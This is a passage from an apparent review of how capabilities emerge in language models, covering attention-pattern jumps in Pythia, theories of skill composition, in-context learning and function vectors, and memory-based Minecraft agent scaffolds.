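The jumps seen in pretraining are different because they appear in the training loss itself, rather than long after it has levelled off. The explanation about discarding memorised answers may therefore not apply to them, but hidden progress is still possible. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers to add each neighbouring pair in a sequence of 16 numbers, modulo 17. The loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, but the share of attention on the correct numbers rose more gradually and began rising while the loss was still flat.

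### Random arrival in language models

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same thing in models trained on ordinary text. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. The sizes ranged from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. Zhao and colleagues had already shown that the seed can determine whether a small model succeeds. The many Pythia checkpoints allowed Baherwani and colleagues to also study when in training a model succeeds.

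The study used four tasks, each a prompt with one correct next token. The model has to finish copying a string of numbers, complete "atten" with "tion" when the word has appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, or choose "Mary" to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". An ability counts as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the correct token is the most probable.

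All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to copy the numbers, while some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned to copy them earlier on average, but the time varied widely between runs of the same size. The other tasks showed the same trends. Many runs at around 160 million parameters never learned to choose "Mary".

The change was sharp within a training run. According to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account by the same team, one 410-million-parameter model gave the correct number a probability near zero for most of training, then about 0.6 one checkpoint later. Probability is continuous, so an all-or-nothing scoring rule can't have produced this jump. But the improvement could have been gradual between checkpoints, which are 1,000 training steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens (under 1%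 of training).

These events are not visible in the average loss. Pythia models of the same size ended with similar training losses but different abilities, much like the Qwen models of Zhao and colleagues. A smooth average can hide many sudden changes if they happen at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found some of these changes by grouping examples whose loss dropped at the same moment. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, this separated the digit positions. When they also split the loss by the direction in which the weights were moving, they could identify the skill of carrying a digit.

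### Patching in a later attention pattern

To find out what had changed inside the Pythia models, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had an ability with the one just before it. They ran a prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded one head's attention pattern. Then they ran the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint with that pattern patched in, leaving the head's values (what it copies) and all the weights unchanged.

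They did this for every head and ranked the heads by how much each patch raised the probability of the correct token. Many heads put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text, so they excluded any head whose attention was merely shifting toward that token. Finally, they patched up to 16 of the top-ranked heads at once.

This recovered most of the later checkpoint's ability. In the copying example, two heads were enough to recover most of the improvement. Before the jump, both spread their attention almost evenly. Afterward, one read from the previous token and the other from the number to copy, much like the pair of heads in an induction circuit. In the sentence about Mary and John, one head had wrongly put much of its attention on "John", and by the next checkpoint most of that attention had moved to "Mary".

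The experiment shows that the earlier model could already use the right attention pattern if it had one. Its feed-forward layers and values were good enough, but it could not yet find the right position. This is stronger evidence that the pattern produces the ability than seeing the two appear together.

This experiment doesn't show that only the heads were missing. A pattern that points at "Mary" already contains the decision that Mary is the answer, and the later model may have used several other components to reach that decision. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to test them, which probably makes the recovery look somewhat better than it would on a new prompt.

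When Baherwani and colleagues tested other prompts for the copying task, they found that the same model could learn to copy different strings at different points in training. In seven runs of the largest model, the sets of 16 important heads for two prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random sets. In one run the overlap was only 7%. The prompts share only some of their important heads, so copying is not quite a single ability that appears all at once. The researchers suspect that a model learns how to copy separately from when to copy.

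### Why the right pattern is hard to find

Ordinary text has no known ideal attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues designed a task that has one. The model receives 16 random bits and must predict 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. For each output, the positions of these three bits stay fixed throughout training. If an output depends on bits 2, 7 and 11, and these are 1, 0 and 1, the output is 0.

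In one parity task, a model sees 16 bits and must predict whether the sum of bits 2, 7 and 11 is odd or even. A model that uses bits 2 and 7 but ignores bit 11 does no better than chance, because bit 11 reverses the answer half the time. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and only the correct choice lets the model predict better than chance.

A one-layer transformer with eight attention heads learned this task in jumps, one output bit at a time. In the jump examined most closely, two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to attending to the correct inputs, and the loss on that output bit fell to zero. The order in which the model learned the bits varied with the random seed.

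The task was hardest when each output depended on about half of the input bits, where the number of possible combinations is greatest. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits out of 16, and the model made almost no progress on that version in 10,000 steps. It could learn any version of the task with eight input bits, but with 32 it failed at nearly all of them except the simplest, where each output depends on a single bit or on every bit.

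To test whether a parity of eight bits is simply harder to calculate than a parity of three, researchers gave the model a hint by adding a constant to the attention scores of the correct positions. With the hint, it learned the eight-bit version in under 1,000 steps, so the difficulty lay in finding the right bits rather than in the calculation. Gopalani and Hu, who introduced this kind of hint, found that weakening attention to the correct positions made the flat stretch last much longer. The flat stretch disappeared when they started training with attention and embedding weights from a finished model, but starting with that model's feed-forward weights did not help.

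Long contexts make learning harder even when the pattern is simple. Baherwani and colleagues trained four-layer models on rows of coloured cells, where each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The rule varies between examples, so the model must infer it from the earlier rows. As the rows got longer, learning became slower and more abrupt, and with 512 cells per row the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. With a hint about which cells to read, it started improving after about 100 steps, however long the rows were.

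Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, explain this delay with a small mathematical model. A network receives T tokens, of which only one matters, and has to learn both to attend to that token and to transform it correctly. Let w measure how well it has learned the transformation, and let a be the relevant token's advantage in attention score. Both start at zero. If d is the number of entries in each token's list, then early in training

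dw/dt ≈ (1 + a)/(T√d)  and  da/dt ≈ w/(T√d)

At first, attention doesn't change, because w is zero and the network can't yet use the right token. The transformation improves only slowly, because the relevant token supplies just 1/T of the network's input. But as w grows, a grows faster, which in turn speeds up w. The loss therefore stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. The length of the flat stretch is roughly proportional to T√d, so doubling the context length at least doubles it.

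The wait grows even faster when two attention patterns have to form together, as in an induction circuit. Zucchet and colleagues trained transformers to look up a value in a list of pairs and found that the wait grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the list made the wait nearly five times as long. Muşat and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model, the wait grows with the square of the context length, which is close to the measured exponent of 2.25.

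Repeating a token in the context made the lookup ability appear up to four times sooner, because the repeated token gets more of the initial attention. With too much repetition, however, the models learned shortcuts that failed on new examples.

### More heads, and a different architecture

If finding a useful attention pattern depends partly on luck, a model with more heads is more likely to find one. Suppose each head has a 5% chance of finding one by a certain point in training, independently of the others. The chance that at least one head succeeds is 1 − 0.95^H for H heads, which is 34% for eight heads and 81% for 32. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* compares heads to lottery tickets for this reason. Real heads are not independent and often have to work together, so the formula is only an illustration.

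Experiments on the synthetic tasks broadly support the idea. Adding heads always helped. When Baherwani and colleagues divided a fixed total width of 128 among different numbers of heads, even a model with 128 heads of width one learned the parity task quickly. The model learned the coloured-cell task more slowly with heads that narrow, probably because they couldn't carry enough information about the rule.

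Larger models did not always do better. On the parity task, adding layers made no difference or made results much worse, and models with eight or 12 layers failed completely. More layers did help on the coloured cells with many possible rules. Larger Pythia models have more heads, but they also differ in other ways, so the number of heads is a plausible but unproven explanation for their earlier success.

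MLP-Mixer, an architecture first used for images, learned the parity task about ten times as efficiently as the transformer. It also made progress with 32 input bits, where the transformer made none. MLP-Mixer replaces attention with a learned network that combines positions in the same way for every input.

The parity task suits MLP-Mixer unusually well because the relevant positions never change. MLP-Mixer did worse than the transformer on the coloured cells. An induction head has to read from a different position in every text, depending on where the earlier match is, which a fixed way of combining positions can't do. Other alternatives to attention, including Mamba and RWKV, did worse than the transformer on both tasks.

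The choice of training data may also help models find new attention patterns sooner. In a trial with four seeds, Baherwani and colleagues trained models on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before moving to ordinary text. These models tended to learn earlier to repeat words, but not to continue numbered lists. Four seeds are too few to show much when the timing varies this widely.

### How far the explanation reaches

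Induction heads don't fit the claim that larger models learn attention patterns sooner. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that model size made no significant difference to when the heads form, in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Two training settings, the number of texts in each training step (B) and their length in tokens (C), predicted the timing almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.986). The number of training tokens needed for the heads to form is proportional to B^0.63 × C^0.38, so doubling B requires about 55% more tokens but 23% fewer steps. Repeating six of the training configurations with three random seeds made little difference.

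Both results could be right. Nearly every text contains repeated phrases, so even a small model is constantly trained on induction, while occasions for choosing "Mary" over "John" are rarer, so learning to do so depends more on chance. The studies also measured different things: Aoyama and colleagues recorded when a head began to read from the right position, while Baherwani and colleagues recorded when the whole model first preferred the right token. A larger model might develop the same head at the same time as a smaller one but use it more effectively.

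In ordinary text, longer contexts can help induction heads form, whereas in artificial tasks they mostly add distractions. In the models of Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads appeared in fewer training steps when the texts were longer, because each step covered more tokens. The heads then developed faster because longer texts contain more repeated phrases. With texts of 16 tokens or fewer, the heads never formed.

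Zucchet and colleagues point out that even simple networks without attention can improve abruptly during training. They add that reports of emergence in large models mostly show a jump once total training compute passes some level. Compute grows with model size and training length, so it is unclear whether longer training, a larger model or both caused the jump. Their theory covers only the effect of longer training.

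The direct evidence from language models is narrower still, because Baherwani and colleagues patched models with at most 410 million parameters, on four elementary tasks where success means predicting a single token. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) reports a sudden increase in retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in a long text, during the training of OLMo-2, a somewhat larger model. But this result comes from one training run, and nobody patched the heads to see what they caused.

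Writing a working program or solving a long maths problem takes hundreds or thousands of tokens, and each step depends on earlier ones. A model might need many attention patterns to do this, along with knowledge stored in its feed-forward layers and some way of choosing what to do next. Learning one more pattern could then make the model suddenly succeed if that was all it lacked, or make no visible difference if something else is still missing.

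## How separate skills combine into new capabilities

A task that needs several skills can go from nearly impossible to fairly easy while each skill improves only moderately. Suppose a program runs only if the model gets five independent things right. The chances multiply, as they do in exact-match scores on long sums, so about 3% of the programs run if the model gets each thing right half the time, and about 77% run if it gets each right 95% of the time. This jump is not an artifact of strict grading, because a program with one fatal bug is useless.

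Turning this into a theory of emergence requires specifying what the skills are, in what order models learn them, and whether a model that has two skills can combine them without practice. Three theories differ on these points.

### Skills as discrete pieces

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and a model has either learned it or not. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and usefulness follows a power law. The k-th quantum helps to predict a fraction p_k of all tokens, where

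p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the fractions add up to 1. Let the loss on a token be b before the model learns the relevant quantum and a afterwards. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of about

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) · n^(−α) / (α·ζ(α+1))

This is a smooth scaling law, even though every quantum arrives in a jump. With α = 1, a = 0 and b = 1, the exact averages are:

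| Quanta learned | Average loss | Drop due to the latest quantum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.00006 |

Learning the hundredth quantum barely changes the average loss, but it reduces the loss from 1 to 0 on the few tokens that depend on it.

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^(−α). If a model must see some fixed number of examples to learn a quantum, rarer quanta require more text, so n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the amount of training data.

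Michaud and colleagues first checked that the mechanism can work. They trained small networks on 500 parity problems at once, with a marker in each input showing which problem to solve, and made some problems much more common than others. The networks learned each problem suddenly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss followed a power law.

Language models fit the theory less neatly. On some tokens, the loss of the Pythia models dropped at one model size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on a single quantum. On most tokens, it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on many quanta, but they concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

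They also tried to find the quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, and grouped those that would change the weights in similar ways during training. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. If the groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the power law that Pythia's loss curve implies, with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is a weak test of it. An exponent of −1.24 would mean that ten times as many parameters cut the reducible loss by 42%, while the Pythia curve implies only 17%.

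A better test came in 2026, from a formula for how model size and data interact. The usual scaling law has separate terms for the two, so it predicts that extra data lowers the loss equally for small and large models. In the quantization model, large models benefit more, because a small one has no room for the additional quanta. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested the law that Michaud derived from this idea:

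L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α

where U is the number of distinct training tokens and E, A, B and α are fitted constants. They trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, and larger models did gain more from extra data. When they fitted both laws to the three smaller datasets and predicted the losses on the largest, the typical error was 0.015 for the quantization law and 0.031 for the usual one. A version with one more adjustable constant reduced it to 0.006.

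This supports the prediction about size and data, but not necessarily the idea of discrete pieces. Xu and colleagues point out that another 2026 theory leads to the same scaling properties. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a "Domino" model with a different assumption about learning. In this model, the number of learned skills grows in proportion to training steps, so the loss falls equally fast with steps and with parameters. The quantization model predicts that the loss falls faster with parameters than with steps. Both models fail if the frequency of the kth most common skill is exactly proportional to 1/k, because they then predict no power-law improvement from adding parameters, contrary to observation.

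### A graph of skills and texts

The quantization model treats skills as independent and has no rule for combining them. Arora and Goyal (2023) focus on combination in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They take it as given that the loss falls with scale and ask what this implies about skills, without trying to explain how training works.

Arora and Goyal's theory uses a graph that links skills to short texts. A link means that understanding the text requires the skill. For example, understanding "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" requires resolving a pronoun, following a cause and knowing something about demonstrations. Arora and Goyal assume that each text needs k skills drawn at random, and that multiple-choice questions such as "Who feared violence?" can test understanding. They also assume that a model's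 loss on these questions closely tracks how far its ordinary loss is above the minimum any model could reach. A model that gives equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of 0.69 nats on the question, all of it avoidable.

A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on texts that need the skill. As the loss falls, the model misunderstands fewer texts, but it may not improve at most skills, because its remaining errors could be concentrated on a few. Random links between skills and texts prevent this when each text needs many skills, because any sizeable set of misunderstood texts then involves a wide spread of skills. For example, if each text needs 16 skills and the model misunderstands 10% of texts, Arora and Goyal's theorem guarantees an error rate of 25% or less on at least 80% of skills. With eight skills per text, that limit on the error rate rises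 to about 31%. Arora and Goyal therefore predict that, at the same loss, models learn more skills from complex texts than from simple ones.

The same theorem covers combinations of skills. If a larger model misunderstands only 5% of texts, and the texts are joined at random into pairs, the model makes a mistake in at most 10% of the joined texts. Each joined text needs 32 skills, which can be treated as 16 random pairs of skills. This matches the earlier case of 16 single skills per text and a 10% error rate, so the guarantee that held for single skills at 10% holds for pairs of skills at 5%. Under a typical scaling law, ten times the parameters and data roughly halve the loss above the floor. One such increase extends the guarantee from single skills to pairs, and a second extends it to groups of four.

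Skill combinations soon outnumber what training could cover. A set of 1,000 skills has about 166 million possible triples. Suppose the training data consists of 10 million texts that need five skills each. Each text contains ten triples, so the texts cover at most 100 million triples and leave out at least 66 million. A model that is competent at 80% of all triples must then be competent at more than 30 million that it has never seen. Arora and Goyal's own example has 10,000 skills, which can form more than 10^27 groups of eight.

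The argument is sound, but much of its conclusion is already contained in its premises. The scaling law describes loss on new texts, and under the theory's assumptions those texts already contain new combinations of skills. A model that understands them must therefore combine skills, but the theory doesn't explain how. The theory also guarantees only average performance, so a model could still fail completely at some combinations.

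*Skill-Mix* (2023) tested the idea on real models by asking them to write a short text on a given topic using a set number of randomly chosen skills. With common skills removed, GPT-4 fully succeeded about 12% of the time with five skills and 8% with six. Based on how often each skill and topic occurs in ordinary text, *Skill-Mix* estimates that at least a third of these successes used combinations absent from the training data.

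*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) puts the chance that a random five-skill combination appeared in training at 11%, assuming a training set of 2 trillion tokens. The five-skill result exceeds this by only a small margin. The six-skill result is stronger evidence, because each additional skill makes a match in the training data less likely. The paper also reports fine-tuning two smaller models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on examples of combined skills. Neither reached 11% on five-skill combinations that included skills held out of the fine-tuning.

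### Thresholds in connected networks

Arora and Goyal's guarantees improve gradually with scale, and they prefer the term "slow emergence". But random graphs can also change abruptly. As random links are added between points, the points at first form many small clusters. Once each point has about one link on average, a single giant cluster begins to form, which physicists call percolation.

*A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) applies this to skills by linking two learned skills if they occur in the same text. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) assumes that a model can combine a set of skills if chains of links connect them all. In a large random graph with c links per skill on average, the share g of skills in the giant cluster satisfies g = 1 − e^(−cg), and the chance that m random skills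 all belong to it is g^m. For a task that needs five skills:

| Average links per skill | Skills in the giant cluster | Chance that all five belong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost none | almost zero |
| 1.2 | 31% | 0.3% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |

A benchmark that mixes tasks with different requirements would show a smoother rise, because it averages over many such curves.

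In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) tested percolation by training a small transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as "man" and "lawyer", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall", divided into ten classes. The model learned to write sentences, to unscramble shuffled ones, and to write sentences containing given words.

In their graph, the points are entities and properties, and a link joins an entity to a property if the two occurred together in training. Suppose the model has seen sentences in which a man walks, a man is stoic and a lawyer walks. A chain runs from "lawyer" through "walks" and "man" to "stoic", so the model could infer that a lawyer can be stoic without having seen an example of one. No chain connects "lawyer" to "rings", which occurs only with "telephone".

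With E entities and K properties, the giant cluster forms after about √(E·K) different entity-property pairs. For a single class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties, this is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs, or 0.25%. The theory predicts that a model can begin to generalise across a whole class after training on a tiny fraction of its pairs.

Training went through three phases. The model learned grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and soon afterwards it improved sharply at unscrambling and at using given words. The loss dropped at the same points, so the scoring rule did not cause these jumps. Much later, the model began to match entities with descriptive properties it had not seen them with. It got 30–35% of these descriptions right, while memorising pairs could account for at most 20%.

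The theory also predicts that the number of steps before this last phase begins should grow with the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should double it. The measurements matched this prediction. For unscrambling descriptive sentences, however, the number of steps grew with the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties required eight times as many steps. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for this. When they doubled the number of entities, the exponent for unscrambling rose to nearly 2, while the exponent for descriptions stayed at 0.5. Percolation may therefore explain when the model learns which words belong together, but not when it learns to use that knowledge in a harder task.

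### Where the theories disagree

The theories differ most clearly over a combination of skills that never occurs in training. If the combination is itself a quantum, the quantization model implies that a model can't learn it without examples. In Arora and Goyal's theory, a model probably acquires it after further scaling. In the percolation model, it becomes available along with many other combinations once its parts belong to the same cluster. *Skill-Mix* is evidence against the first answer, but it can't distinguish between the other two because it did not follow a model through training to see whether combinations arrive gradually or together. Nobody has yet shown a percolation threshold in a real language model, but Lubana and colleagues suggest looking for one in Pythia's checkpoints.

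In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked how models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters learned 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones during training. One composite task, turning "run" into "RUNNING", requires both adding "-ing" and capitalising. They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models, even those trained on different data, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

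This fits the quantization model's fixed order of learning. It could still be consistent with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that the timing of an ability varies widely with the random seed. Liu and colleagues compared tasks of very different difficulty at checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart, so the seed could shift when each ability appears by several billion tokens and leave most of the ranking intact. The agreement between models also became much weaker when Liu and colleagues measured progress relative to each model's own best score.

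Liu and colleagues found that models learned a composite task no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 cases, as one would expect if models build abilities from simpler ones. In 19 cases models learned it before one of its parts, and in three before both. The researchers could also predict how a model would learn a composite task by looking at tasks that produced similar hidden states. When they used only simple tasks to make these predictions, the average error in accuracy rose by 13.5 percentage points. Composite tasks therefore seem to share something that their parts lack, which counts against treating skills as independent pieces that simply add up.

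### What counts as a skill

A model can hardly learn a composite task before the skills it relies on, so the exceptions suggest that the model doesn't use some of the simple tasks as components. The three strongest exceptions all involve giving the first letter of a word, which looks elementary to a person. Liu and colleagues chose their simple tasks by intuition and don't claim that these tasks are the basic units of a model's computation.

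None of the theories solves this problem. Michaud and colleagues identify quanta only after training, by grouping a model's predictions, and the result depends on how many groups they choose. Arora and Goyal deliberately leave skills undefined, which makes their theorem general but hard to refute. Lubana and colleagues know the structure of their language because they designed it, but nobody has an equivalent description of English. In Pythia, even copying a string, which seems like one skill, depends on partly different attention heads for different strings.

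The choice of list also affects whether a model seems to go beyond its training. A list of 100 broad skills has only 161,700 combinations of three, and a large corpus could easily contain them all. If each broad skill is split into ten narrower ones, there are 166 million such combinations, and the same model, trained on the same text, may appear to have mastered millions of new ones. To test these theories properly, researchers would need to choose the list of skills before looking at what the model can do, ideally based on the model's internal mechanisms.

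## What a fixed model gains from examples, memory and tools

The prompt "hot:" doesn't show a base model that the user wants the opposite. If the prompt is "big: small, early: late, hot:", the model will probably answer "cold". Researchers call this in-context learning. Because the weights are fixed, the improvement must come from the prompt and from what the model learned in training. Likewise, when an agent with fixed weights plays a game for a day, it keeps only what returns to its input as notes, programs or a record of earlier moves.

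### Inferring a task from examples

A common account treats in-context learning as approximate Bayesian inference. The web contains translations, lists of opposites, quizzes and many other kinds of text, and a model predicts the next token better if it can work out which kind it is reading. Let P(t) be the probability that the model gives to task t before it sees any examples. After n examples,

P(t | examples) ∝ P(t) × P(example 1 | t) × … × P(example n | t)

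The model's prediction is then an average of the predictions for each task, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose a model initially gives the task "opposites" a probability of 1%, and each example is ten times as probable under that task as under the alternatives. That probability rises to 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three. The model could therefore go from failure to success within a few examples, although each example adds the same amount of evidence.

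The account describes what an ideal predictor would do, but not how a transformer does it. A rival account is that pretraining teaches models a general way of learning from examples, which they can apply to unfamiliar tasks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* that both accounts describe which problems in-context learning can solve but do not explain the mechanism.

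Examples with wrong answers also help, which is hard for the simplest Bayesian account to explain. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on six simple tasks such as naming capitals. They kept only the questions that it answered correctly after ten good examples. It got 5.5% of these right without examples and 39.1% with examples whose answers had been shuffled. A list that pairs France with Tokyo is strong evidence against "name the capital", but it still shows that the answer should be a capital city. A Bayesian account can explain this if it allows for errors in the text, but allowing for them also makes the account harder to refute.

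### A task in a single vector

Todd and colleagues then looked for where the model represents the task. They ran GPT-J on many prompts with correct examples of one task and averaged each attention head's output at the last token. They then ran it on prompts with shuffled answers and replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. If the probability of the right answer rose, that head carried information about the task. They repeated this for all 448 heads and kept the ten with the largest average effect across tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of those ten heads' average outputs for that task.

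To test the vector, they added it to the hidden state at the last position of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers:

| Model | No examples | No examples, plus vector | Shuffled answers | Shuffled answers, plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

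The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued 'The word "x", means', with a real word in place of x, it gave the word's opposite 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

The vector seems to trigger a procedure that the model already has. It has little effect when added in the late layers, so the layers after it must still do most of the computation. It often encodes the kind of words that the task produces, but Todd and colleagues could not reconstruct a working vector from that information alone. This suggests that pretraining supplies the knowledge of opposites and the examples select it.

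These are simple tasks with short answers, and the percentages cover only questions that the model could already answer with examples. The method may not work on every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to make Gemma 3 models perform a task without examples, and that they mostly take effect at the colon before the answer.

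Research on function vectors also changes how we understand the role of induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues had linked to in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used 26 tasks to find the function-vector heads and 19 others for testing. They disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average. Disabling the function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling the induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models.

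Some heads do both jobs, which had made induction heads look more important than they were. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top function-vector heads intact and disabled only the remaining induction heads, models above 1 billion parameters did about as well as when they lost random heads. Both studies used the term "in-context learning", but for different abilities. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much easier later tokens are to predict than earlier ones, and induction heads mattered more for that.

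Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. They speculate that induction makes the more abstract function-vector mechanism easier to learn. If so, an induction head could be necessary for an ability to develop even though the finished model hardly uses that head.

### How examples shape an answer

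A function vector represents the task, but the model must also combine the task with the question. Xu and colleagues studied this with a reverse dictionary. The prompt gives pairs of descriptions and words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and the model has to answer "moon". The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got 75% right after one example and 88% after 24.

From about the middle layers onward, the hidden states for different concepts kept nearly the same arrangement relative to one another. Xu and colleagues identified the directions that made up this arrangement, which they call a conceptual subspace. They then corrupted parts of the prompt and replaced only the part of the hidden state in this subspace with its value from a run on the intact prompt. This restored 91% of the lost log-probability of the correct word when they corrupted the descriptions in the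 examples, 88% when they corrupted the example answers, and 98% when they corrupted the question. Random subspaces of the same size restored far less.

They also took the difference between the hidden states for two concepts under one set of examples, converted it to match the arrangement under another set, and added it to the hidden states there. The model's preference shifted from one word towards the other, almost as strongly as when the difference came from the same set of examples. This suggests that the model uses the same structure under both sets.

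The relevant attention heads seem to work in two stages. Those up to about layer 40 of 80 mostly read from the examples and build up the subspace, while later heads mostly read from the question.

Removing the subspace weakened the ability but did not destroy it, so the model must have other ways to reach the answer. At the most sensitive layers, the removal cut the log-probability of the right word by a little over 1, which means the probability typically fell to just over a third of its previous value. It was less clear that smaller models relied on the subspace, and the mechanism may therefore depend on scale. The method finds only linear structure shared by several layers, so it could miss other information the model uses.

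### Does in-context learning explain emergence?

Lu and colleagues claim that many emergent abilities are in-context learning combined with memory. A fair test of this claim requires prompts without examples and models without instruction tuning, since an instruction might help a tuned model identify a task much as examples do. If an ability disappears under these conditions, it probably depended on in-context learning.

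*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Elhady and colleagues that supports such a link. When they continued a model's pretraining but abruptly switched to a new language, its in-context learning collapsed almost entirely within 2,000 steps. The model could still learn the language, but the abilities that normally follow did not appear.

However, failure without examples is hard to interpret. GPT-J almost never gives the opposite of a word given on its own, but adding a function vector is enough to make it do so. The vector probably contains no list of opposites, so the model already had the knowledge and lacked only an indication of the task. In-context learning is also one of the phenomena that Gan and colleagues describe as absent from small models. The claim could therefore reduce many mysteries to one, which would be progress, but it would not explain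 why larger models learn better from examples.

### One turn of an agent

A scaffold extends in-context learning over many calls to the model. One example is a Minecraft agent whose goal is to get obsidian, a rock that forms when water meets lava. The scaffold first gives the model a text description of the agent's position, health, inventory and surroundings. It then searches the agent's memory for entries related to the goal and adds them to the prompt, such as a note that mining obsidian requires a diamond pickaxe. The model writes a short program, perhaps to walk to a lava pool and pour out a bucket of water. The game runs the program and returns the new state or an error message, which becomes part of the next prompt. If something useful happened, the agent stores a lesson or saves the program for later.

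Voyager (2023) made this design well known. Its automatic curriculum proposes the next task, because abstract goals such as "explore" were hard to carry out without one. The model then writes a program and revises it in response to feedback. A separate check determines whether the task succeeded, and successful programs go into a skill library. Each part compensates for something a model with fixed weights does badly over a long game, such as choosing a manageable goal, detecting failure or remembering a solution.

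Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenKAGE*, removed parts of a newer scaffold one at a time. Their agents play in groups of three, each in its own copy of the same world. They keep private memories of events and share more general lessons and programs. There is no curriculum, so each agent sets its own goals. The table shows results after 30 game days for the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 30 agents per version:

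| Version | Diamond tools | Obsidian | Reached the Nether | Deaths per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 24 | 6 | 4 | 16.2 |
| No sharing | 21 | 2 | 1 | 17.4 |
| No memory of events | 19 | 0 | 0 | 11.6 |
| No general lessons or skills | 15 | 0 | 0 | 14.5 |
| No retrieval | 12 | 0 | 0 | 15.6 |
| None of these parts | 16 | 0 | 0 | 27.9 |

The Nether is a separate dimension that players enter through an obsidian portal. The zeros suggest that memory, lessons and retrieval are all necessary to get that far, but the evidence is weak. Agents in a group influence one another, so each group counts as one result, and only four of ten groups with the full scaffold produced obsidian. If a removed part made no difference, a gap of four groups to none would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that ten runs can't show which part matters most. The drop in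 deaths is clearer, and about two thirds of it came from agents repeating fewer of their own fatal mistakes.

More information did not always help. In another version, the agents shared their lessons word for word instead of merging similar ones. None got obsidian, though two had complete instructions and suitable programs and tried for days. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the useful rules were buried among many reports of the same failures.

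A scaffold can also make a model worse. Yuan and colleagues re-implemented Voyager for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and only one of its 30 agents made diamond tools, compared with 16 for the planner alone. The Voyager agents died an average of 229 times each, usually from something that had killed them before. This suggests that the benefit of a scaffold may not carry over to a new model and setting. It doesn't show how good Voyager was in 2023, because the re-implementation differs from the original and comes from the developers of a competing system.

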